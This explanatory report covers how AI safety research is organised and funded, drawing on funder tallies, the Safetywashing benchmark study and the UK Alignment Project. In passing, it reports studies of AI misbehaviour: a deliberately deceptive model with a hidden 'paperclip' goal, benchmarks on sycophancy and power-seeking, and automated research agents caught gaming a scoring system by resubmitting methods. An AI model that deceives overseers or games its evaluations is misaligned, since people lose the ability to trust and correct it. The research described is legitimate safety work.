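# Organising and funding AI safety research: proposals and institutional designs

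## Who does AI safety research and who pays for it

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control, and how to prevent it. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Universities, nonprofit organisations and state-backed institutes do the rest. Companies, philanthropists and governments fund the research with cash and free use of computers and models. Before 2023 the field was small and relied mostly on donations. It now has much more money, and governments, donors and researchers have proposed competing plans for how to fund the research, where to base it and who should choose its questions.

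### What counts as safety research

Researchers often test a model for dangerous abilities by giving it tasks an attacker would want done, such as breaking into a computer system, and recording how far it gets without human help. Evaluators at national AI institutes have tracked the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can finish unaided. By early 2026 that length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a white paper on who funds research into AI-enabled cyberattacks. A few months earlier, the estimated doubling time had been eight months.

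Other researchers study why a model deceives people and whether training can stop it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, from 2023, follows a project at Anthropic in which Evan Hubinger set out to build a deceptive version of the company's model, Claude. Its open goal would be to answer helpfully, and its hidden goal would be to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then apply reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train a model on people's judgements of its answers, and check whether the hidden goal survived. If it did, developers could not rely on RLHF to remove deception. If it disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret because, as Hubinger conceded, the team might not have tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

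Hubinger's project is alignment research. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology defines alignment as the effort to steer advanced AI systems so that they reliably act as people intend.

Capabilities research, by contrast, aims to make AI systems able to do more. The line between the two is blurry because a lot of work, such as RLHF, makes a model both safer and a better product. When Anthropic calculated in 2026 how much of its research computing went to safety, it counted alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) as safety work. If computing advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A company with the opposite rule could report a larger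 safety share for the same work, so a figure for safety spending means little unless readers know how mixed work was classified.

### Where the research happens

Safety researchers at a frontier developer have the most direct access to the models they study. They can examine a model during training and before release, look at its internal workings and run experiments on the company's own machines. When Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute in March 2026, an in-house unit that studies the effects of AI on society, it said the unit would have information "available only to builders of frontier AI systems", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* (2026). The company also has very large resources. It reported $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What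 Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

Safety teams have no first claim on their company's resources. In a draft share prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled people, according to The Indian Express (*$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*). The company also decides what its researchers may publish.

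University researchers can generally publish what they find and choose questions with no commercial use, but they lack computing power. The Paris Peace Forum cites a count of notable AI models in 2025 in which 87 came from industry and one from academia. Public computing for research is growing but remains a fraction of what companies have. The shortage affects even researchers who only want to test other people's models. A model's measured ability keeps rising as the evaluator uses more computing power on the test, so a team with a small budget will tend to underestimate what the model can do. University grants also arrive slowly, mostly through annual calls with several rounds of review. Researchers told the forum that some of their threat scenarios went out of date while they were still preparing the project.

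Most academics have limited model access, meaning what outsiders may do with a developer's system, and the developers who grant it can withdraw it. Even a company's own programme for outsiders may offer little access. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which opened for applications in April 2026, gives fellows a stipend, computing support and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to the company's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).

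Nonprofits can specialise, and they have no product to protect. A few have become sizeable. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from funders including the grantmakers Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). That is a large amount for a research nonprofit, though very small compared with what an AI developer spends on computing.

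Nonprofits, like universities, rely on developers' goodwill for access, and they may have to give up some freedom to publish in return for the best access. In late 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reported on an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had given it unusually deep access. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's notice that some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk "were redacted", and he says Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, sets out a plan to go further and embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

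State institutes come closest to having an insider's access to AI models without being paid by the companies that build them. An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced models and does or funds research on their risks. The Paris Peace Forum found that where access to the most capable models has improved, it has improved mainly for these institutes and the evaluators they approve, and that some jurisdictions have begun to make it compulsory. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has assessed dozens of frontier models, but it did some of that work in classified settings, so the public will not see all the results. An institute's budget and mandate also depend on the government of the day. The American centre took its present name in 2025, and the current administration has narrowed its work towards national security.

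### How the field grew

This division of labour is recent. From about 2016 the field grew largely on steady funding from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which had given it about $330 million by 2023. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. There were few other donors. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, so did a research fund that had committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in its nine months of existence. The fund's grantees suddenly lost their support, and no other funder was ready to replace it.

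Governments entered the field in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and the European Union were among those that signed a declaration there on the risks of the most advanced AI. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, around the same time. The United States, Japan and Canada followed with their own, France launched one in January 2025, and Germany's National Security Council approved another in June 2026. Governments now had a standing capacity to test frontier models themselves for the first time. Previously, they had depended on companies and a few donor-funded groups to tell them what the models could do.

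Funding rose sharply in 2026. In February the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK institute runs with outside partners, made its first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries. In October the British government announced a package of about £600 million against AI threats. The same month Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. It named nonprofit donations, direct payments to particular groups and help with the effects of AI on jobs as possible uses, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. It is therefore unclear how much will reach safety research.

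### What the money adds up to

No reliable total exists for company spending on safety research, which may well be the largest source of funding. The best public figure comes from Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that between 13 and 20 July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, as did 12% of the portion that AI agents directed.

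Multiplying the $8.95 billion computing bill by 6% would not give Anthropic's half-year spending on safety research, because the bill also covers running Claude for paying customers, whereas the percentage covers research alone. Neither figure includes safety researchers' salaries. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing than training large models does, so a share of computing may understate the share of people or effort. The percentage may also soon be out of date. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's computing and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. The September draft of the prospectus gave no dollar figure for safety research. Without such figures from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their rivals, nobody outside the companies can calculate an industry total.

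Philanthropic funding is easier to count, partly because foundations publish many of their grants. The most complete recent tally is the *ai safety funder bulletin*, an online digest for people seeking or giving money in the field. Its larger entries are listed below.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | A post by Luke Muehlhauser |
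| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate from $130m of announced grants and a wider giving plan |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | An announced range of $20–40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate |

The bulletin gives no grand total. Its rows, including those for small funders, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but these sums are rough at best. Some money appears twice, since one funder may give through another. The row for Longview, an adviser founded in 2018, seems especially uncertain. The bulletin reports that Longview had directed $266 million to AI risk by June 2026, while the Paris Peace Forum reports just over $204 million by the same month. Using the lower figure would reduce the row's 2026 estimate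 to about $230 million.

More importantly, the rows include far more than research. The bulletin's profile of Coefficient Giving lists spending on training programmes, events, media, shared offices and career grants, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The Paris Peace Forum gives a much lower figure for philanthropic funding of AI safety and security research alone, around $200 million a year, which it takes from a 2025 handbook chapter by Campos and Schiff. That figure probably misses the latest growth. It is the better guide to what donors were spending on research before the recent surge, while the bulletin's sums better show how fast the whole field's income is rising. Most of that rise comes from donors who have been in the field for years. The bulletin's compiler notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the growing prominence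 of AI has brought in few large new givers.

There is no reliable international total for government funding either, and the headline figures are misleading. Italy's 2025 AI law earmarks up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, but that money goes to companies as venture capital. The Japanese institute and the American centre test models but fund no outside research, and the new German body has no plans to fund any yet. Universities in the United States turn mainly to the National Science Foundation for government funding, and its budget is under pressure. Canada's institute has a research programme of about C$27 million.

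Britain publishes the most about its spending, but even its figures need careful reading. The October package includes an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*, which relays a report by Channel NewsAsia. That money covers testing models as well as research, and the report gives no period for the spending. The rest of the £600 million goes largely to biosecurity, cyber defence and support for British AI firms. The Alignment Project's £27 million is for research, but only part of it is public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funds among the other backers. Adding the full £27 million to a government total while also counting what companies and donors gave would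 count their contributions twice.

The last source is computing in kind, where a company lets researchers use its models or data centres free of charge and puts a price on the gift. The largest such pledge for 2026 in the public record of British funding is the "up to £200 million" in model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic offered to the UK biosecurity initiative. That figure is a maximum for one initiative on biological threats; no total exists for credits to safety research in general. Credits are also worth less than they look, because they presumably cost the giver less than the list price and allow only ordinary use of a model, which is the shallowest form of access. Researchers cannot use them to inspect a model's internal workings.

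### The decisions any design has to make

Every plan for organising AI safety research determines, explicitly or by default, who pays, who employs the researchers, who grants access to the models, who chooses the questions and who certifies the findings. Different parties can hold these roles, so a group with its own money may still need a company's permission to study a model.

The Alignment Project is designed to separate funding from project selection. Companies, foundations and public bodies all contribute, while the UK institute selects the projects through its own process. OpenAI said that its money would not influence that process, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. It also said that frontier developers are best placed for work that needs advanced models and large-scale computing, but that outside teams are worth funding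 because they can pursue ideas that fit no company's plans. OpenAI has more control over the OpenAI Safety Fellowship. It pays the fellows, supplies their mentors, names the priority topics and limits what they may see, although they can work in the offices of Constellation, a nonprofit in Berkeley.

People often choose research questions without noticing that they are making a choice. The Paris Peace Forum argues that when a single foundation paid for most of the field, its strategic preferences shaped fellowships, academic grants and new organisations at once. Researchers the forum consulted said they had shifted their programmes towards available funding and away from the gaps they thought most serious. Computing power has a similar effect, since researchers tend to study questions that need frontier-scale machines only in places that have them.

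Certification gets the least attention of the five. Somebody has to judge whether a test shows what its makers claim, and the testing of models for hacking ability has no agreed standard yet for adequate evidence. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, carries little authority, but it addresses certification and answers nearly all of the questions. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Governments would pay for companies with a charter like a central bank's. The companies would employ technical experts, could not build AGI themselves and would answer to boards of scientists, ethicists and civil-society representatives. They would have the power to audit developers and block unsafe releases.

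The weakness is that the companies would certify safeguards they had designed themselves. The power to block a release would also make them regulators, which would require a government to pass a law as well as provide the funding.

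## The argument that AI safety research is underfunded

Companies already do much of the world's AI safety research, so anyone who wants governments or donors to pay for more has to explain why companies won't do enough themselves. The usual explanation is that safety research, like street lighting, is a public good, meaning that many people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. Private buyers tend to underfund public goods because each can benefit from what the others pay for.

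### The public-good argument

Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

1. A finding that makes advanced AI less dangerous benefits everyone the AI could have harmed.
2. A developer whose AI causes a disaster bears only part of the harm.
3. Once a developer publishes a safety finding, its rivals can use it for free.
4. Developers therefore spend less on safety research than would be best for society.

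Suppose a harm would cost society *H*, and a project costing *C* would lower its probability by *Δp*. Society gains if *Δp* × *H* is greater than *C*, but a developer that would bear a share *s* of the harm gains only if *s* × *Δp* × *H* is greater than *C*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, a $10 million project that cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 million to society, ten times its cost. A developer that would bear 5% of the harm would gain only $5 million from the project, so it would lose money by paying for it. It would turn down any project with this benefit that cost more than $5 million, although society would gain from the project at any cost up to $100 million.

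Free copying by rivals makes a safety finding more valuable to society, since one company's discovery can make every company's models safer. But it also leaves the company that paid for the discovery with no lead over its competitors. A developer would have a better reason to do the research if it could keep the finding secret and advertise the safest model on the market, though its rivals' models would then stay as dangerous as before.

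Governments face a milder version of the same problem. A country that pays for safety research bears only part of the worldwide harm the research aims to prevent, and other countries can read the results. So the argument supports sharing the cost among countries as well as moving some of it from companies to taxpayers.

The logic is sound, and most economists would probably agree, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on *Δp*, the amount by which a project lowers the chance of disaster, which nobody can observe. In the example, the project is not worthwhile even for society if *Δp* is less than 0.01 percentage points. No existing method could distinguish a project that achieves 0.1 points from one that achieves 0.01. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect underfunding in general, but it does not identify any particular project that deserves funding.

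### What companies pay for anyway

The condition also leaves out what a developer earns from safer products. A bank won't buy a chatbot that leaks its customers' data, so the developer has a reason to fix the leak regardless of how much of the losses from a future disaster it would bear. In the example, an extra $5 million in profit would let the developer break even on the project.

In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) tries to separate the problems companies will fix from those they won't. Companies deal with failures that hurt their income, such as bad customer service from a chatbot or a crash by a self-driving car, because customers complain or might sue. Kraprayoon expects them to neglect basic research into why models develop unexpected abilities, which is expensive and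 earns little in the short term. Protecting AI infrastructure against hostile states may take years, and companies may fail to coordinate on it unless a buyer makes clear that it wants the result. Accidents caused by interactions among many AI agents are harder still, since it may be unclear whom to hold responsible. Kraprayoon bases these predictions on companies' incentives and gives no figures for what they spend in these areas.

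Legal liability can narrow the gap by raising the developer's share of the harm. In the example, a rise from 5% to 10% would let the company break even without a subsidy. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposes that regulators hold frontier developers legally accountable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, partly to give them a reason to invest in safety.

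Liability works best for moderate harms with an obvious cause. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so a large enough disaster would bankrupt it and leave most of the loss with other people. A lawsuit also needs a defendant and a surviving plaintiff. Liability is therefore weakest against the catastrophes that worry many safety researchers most, which makes the case for outside funding stronger there.

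### Safety scores that rise on their own

Because safety and usefulness overlap, some of what people count as safety progress would happen without any safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much. The title is their term for presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the single dimension along which the models differed most. That dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, and each model's position on it served as its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and compared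 the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which runs from 100% for identical rankings to −100% for opposite ones.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
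| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Several of the safety benchmarks thus tracked general ability more closely than the capability benchmarks usually tracked each other. A developer could expect to score higher on those safety benchmarks just by training a larger model.

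A truthful model is still safer than an untruthful one, however it became truthful. But the high correlations with capability weaken the case for subsidy, because a donor who pays for a higher TruthfulQA score may be funding an improvement that ordinary commercial development would have produced anyway. The case for subsidising work on sycophancy looks much stronger, because the more capable models did worse on it.

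A correlation across models can't show whether a particular training technique made a particular model safer, and a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. The chat models dated from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, and the pattern may have changed since. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring the correlation for each new benchmark because they found it hard to guess in advance. Even careful labelling by a benchmark's creators may not help. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions meant as a comparison for the ambiguous ones that reveal bias. Google DeepMind reported results on the comparison questions as a safety measure, although their correlation with capability was 76.8%.

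### How large the shortfall might be

The Paris Peace Forum calculated in July 2026 that philanthropy puts about one dollar into AI safety and security research for every four hundred invested in advancing AI capabilities. A reference note gives the inputs as about $200 million a year in philanthropy and "hundreds of billions" of dollars in capability investment. These don't quite match the ratio, since four hundred times $200 million is $80 billion, and investment of $200 billion would make the ratio one to a thousand.

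The ratio also leaves out the safety research that companies and governments pay for. At Anthropic, where safety work got about 6% of research computing, the ratio was closer to one to sixteen. That figure can't fairly replace the forum's either, since it covers one unusually safety-minded company and counts only computing. But the gap between the two ratios shows how much the result depends on what is counted.

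Even an accurate ratio of capability investment to safety spending couldn't establish that safety research is underfunded. Building data centres costs far more than employing researchers, so capability investment would be far larger even if every good safety project had all the money it could use. Whether the field is underfunded depends on how much additional money would achieve. The Paris Peace Forum itself concludes that the main constraint is how funders allocate money, more than a shortage of it.

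In October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit in Britain, a group of researchers called on AI companies and governments to devote at least a third of their AI research and development funding to safety and ethical use. The group, which included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also called for legal liability (Insurance Journal, 2023). *Science* published the final version of the group's paper in May 2024.

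Bengio and colleagues offer little support for the figure of one-third. They appeal to the stakes and describe a third as "comparable to" funding for AI capabilities. That comparison is loose, because capabilities would get twice as much as safety if they received the other two-thirds. The article makes a better case for a large increase of some kind. It cites estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and it argues that bigger models won't automatically solve the open problems. Relatively few people have worked on many of those problems, so more research may bring progress. Bengio and colleagues also admit that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

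These arguments would support a quarter or a half about as well as a third, so the target is probably best understood as a demand that safety become one of a developer's main activities. The target would also be hard to enforce, because "safety and ethical use" covers everything from reducing bias to defending against cyberattacks, and a company could reach a third partly by relabelling existing work.

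In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers how much it would be worth paying to avoid a catastrophe. The paper starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American government agencies use when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American economic output per head.

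How much to spend then depends on what the spending achieves. For modest amounts, Jones gives an approximation:

optimal share of GDP ≈ willingness to pay − 1 / (*ξ* × *T*)

Here *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *ξ* is the fraction of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1%, half of it is avoidable, *T* is ten years and *ξ* is one half. Willingness to pay, after discounting, is about 60% of a year's GDP. Subtracting 1 / (0.5 × 10), or 20%, leaves 40%. That is too large for the approximation to hold, and the full model gives 15.8% of GDP a year. If the risk is halved, it gives 8.3%.

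These sums are enormous, even without placing any value on future generations. But if a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the avoidable risk, the amount to subtract rises to 100%, well above the 60% that people would be willing to pay, and the best level of spending is zero. Jones considers a wide range of values for *ξ* because nobody knows the true one. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile in most of his scenarios, though he told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

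His estimate covers every way of reducing the risk, including safeguards, defences against engineered viruses and slower deployment as well as research. It strongly supports the view that society should be willing to pay a great deal for effective protection, but it does not show whether safety research is effective enough to justify the spending.

### What more money would buy

If a large developer had a research budget of $10 billion, to use an illustrative figure, a one-third share for safety would be $3.3 billion. That is nearly double what the whole field can expect in 2026 from the donors in the *ai safety funder bulletin*. Whether researchers could spend that much well depends on what they are short of: trained people, computing time or model access.

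Model access is the hardest of these to buy, because a larger grant doesn't oblige a developer to provide it. Laws and negotiated agreements can do more to secure access than donations can.

Money can attract researchers, but they are not always new to the field. The Paris Peace Forum found that research on AI-enabled cyberattacks needs a rare combination of skills in machine learning and practical security, and that well-resourced laboratories draw such people away with higher pay and better computing. A nonprofit that matched those salaries might hire someone already doing safety research elsewhere, and training newcomers takes longer.

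Funders are also slow to pay out grants. An American philanthropist told the forum that five months from a call for proposals to payment was a best case, and that board approval and the payment process both caused delays. The forum also cites studies suggesting that earmarked programmes change what scientists work on only gradually, and that new money tends to strengthen existing networks of collaborators. Suddenly doubling grants could therefore produce much less than double the research, at least for the first few years.

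Computing time is easier to buy on the open market than to get within a frontier developer, where it has to come from some other use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that initially gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. More safety research means either worse service for customers or slower progress on capabilities, which also delays better models for customers.

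Gan's scenario starts with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Moving computing power from customers to safety work, with more of it moved early on, reduces that chance to 51%. Customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would otherwise have received during the period of rapid progress. If the starting chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these figures as results of a scenario built on judgements about risk, so they don't measure the real benefit of safety computing. They do suggest that the price of the chips may understate what a developer gives up, which is another reason to expect companies to do too little safety work.

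The shortage of people may be changing fastest, because AI agents can now do some of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a test of this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They built automated researchers from the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing (prompt injection).

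For each kind of behaviour, a group of agents surveyed the literature. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again.

The score measured how far training had closed the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance. It combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The experimenters rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also banned copying answers from a stronger model and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents as a check.

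On the hidden benchmark, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They generally reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke misconduct.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no detectable difference.

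The automated researchers were also much cheaper. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so a single idea could cost $1,200. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours comes to about $960, not counting the chips used for training.

The experimenters acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents could learn from their results and keep the best of roughly 150 attempts. Taking the highest of that many noisy scores overstates how good the winning attempt was. The strongest researchers at frontier developers might also have done better than the volunteers, given more time and a larger incentive. People at Anthropic ran the study on an Anthropic model, and the same model checked the agents' code for rule-breaking.

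The monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

A smaller trial came closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on the Petri audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This comparison covers just the ten behaviours that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve.

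The more serious limit is that people had already done the difficult part by working out what to measure. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so each behaviour needed several well-designed tests. An agent has nothing to optimise when a failure is new, or so rare that nobody has built a test for it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much of alignment research is of this kind. Many of its important tasks have no clear standard of success, and people find it hard to tell good work from bad. Automated research on such tasks could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident that a new model was safe when it wasn't. The Anthropic experiment doesn't refute this, since its designers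 deliberately chose problems that benchmarks could score.

Cheap automated research would narrow the funding gap. If AI agents cut the cost of the illustrative $10 million project to $4 million, the developer's $5 million benefit would exceed the cost, and the project would not need a donor. That seems plausible for research on sycophancy or prompt injection, where tests exist and customers complain. Donors and governments would then do better to pay people to design tests for failures that nobody can yet measure, and to check research that agents produce faster than anyone can read it.

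## Government grants, prizes and contracts

A government that wants more safety research than companies will pay for can hire its own researchers or pay people outside government. Outsiders bring a wider range of skills, but the government has to tell them what it wants, which is often the hardest part in AI safety. How precisely it has to specify this depends largely on whether it pays through grants, prizes or contracts.

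### Ways to pay

| Instrument | Who chooses the project | When the state pays | What goes wrong if the goal is badly specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grants | Researchers propose, reviewers select | During the work | Money goes to loosely related projects |
| Managed programme | A manager with a technical goal | During the work, in stages | Every team works towards the wrong goal |
| Prize | Competitors choose their approach, judges pick the winner | After success | Someone wins without solving the real problem |
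| Procurement | Officials write a specification, suppliers bid | On delivery | The state gets what it ordered and can't use it |
| Computing time | Reviewers allot hours on public machines | In kind, during the work | Scarce machines run unimportant experiments |
| Core funding | The leaders of the funded organisation | In advance, usually by instalments | The organisation drifts and is hard to close |

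Prizes suit goals that a judge can check. The state pays nothing for failed attempts, but competitors have to cover their own costs, so a university group without spare money may not enter. In safety research, the greater danger is that the winner meets the stated goal without improving safety. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the TruthfulQA test rise with general ability, so a prize for the best score would probably go to whoever had the most capable model.

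Procurement can also take the form of an advance market commitment, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product that doesn't exist yet if someone can make it to an agreed standard. Britain's science department, DSIT, has tried this with AI hardware. Its *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* offers up to £100 million of support, with the government acting as "first customer" for British start-ups. Chips suit this arrangement because a buyer can measure their speed and electricity use, whereas nobody has an equally good measure of whether a model is honest.

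Public computing time helps researchers who have salaries but lack the hardware for their experiments. Britain's AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, offers allocations from 10,000 to 1.4 million hours of chip time, according to techUK's *UK Government launches ‘AI for Science Strategy’* (2025). The smallest allocation would keep about 14 chips busy for a month, and the largest nearly 2,000. These allocations are enough for serious experiments on open models, but they don't give researchers access to companies' unreleased models.

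With core funding, the state backs an organisation and lets its leaders choose the projects. The state can limit its risk by paying in stages. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, is giving two new AI laboratories about £8 million each and will release more after an assessment in autumn 2026. They do general AI research, but the same arrangement could support a safety laboratory. At the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which studies AI's effects on national security, the British government instead used an initial £8.22 million to try to attract further investment from industry, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead*.

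### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, Britain's main experiment with open grants for safety research, on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the original backers, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the research organisation CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and two British public funders, UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Researchers could seek grants of up to £1 million and a share of up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. Private funders also offered venture capital to teams with a product to sell.

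The fund gave applicants a fairly broad brief. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security even if they try to (usually called "control"), and how to design systems that don't try to (usually called "alignment").

The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* sets out the selection process. Applicants from anywhere in the world first sent a short expression of interest. Reviewers judged it on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether anyone could act on the results, and whether the team could deliver. Those who passed this stage spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, an expert assigned to help them. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the full applications.

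The sponsors matter because the fund wanted people from outside the field. An economist or mathematician may have a useful technique but little idea of which alignment problem it could solve, and would probably lose to established safety researchers if the fund judged only first drafts.

The UK AI Security Institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13. Most rejections came at the first stage, for which the published timetable allowed one week. A quick first review saves everyone time, but it is also the stage where reviewers are most likely to miss an unusual idea.

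By the February 2026 awards, new partners such as Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute had helped increase the fund to £27 million. If the whole sum went to the 60 projects, the average award was about £450,000.

The institute picked out three projects to show the range:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
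- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues, are studying how rules and incentives could shape AI behaviour. One question is what an AI system should remember and what it should deliberately forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, developers could better predict what kind of model their training will produce.

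Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, though the institute says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The advisory board also includes people with ties to developers. Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*), and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind.

The fund is less unified than its headline total suggests, because the UK AI Security Institute lets each funder score applications by its own criteria and offer grants on its own terms. OpenAI, which gives its money through the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, has promised that the money won't influence selection. But this is only one funder's promise, and the rules would allow a company to favour the projects it liked.

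The institute normally pays successful teams monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, so it can stop paying if a project stalls. But a small nonprofit has to find the first month's salaries elsewhere, unless it persuades the institute to pay in advance.

Published results have started to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a September paper on a stage of training that comes before a model's final tuning, credits both a grant from the project and Coefficient Giving, so the result can't be attributed to public money alone. Seven months after the awards, it is too early to judge the portfolio.

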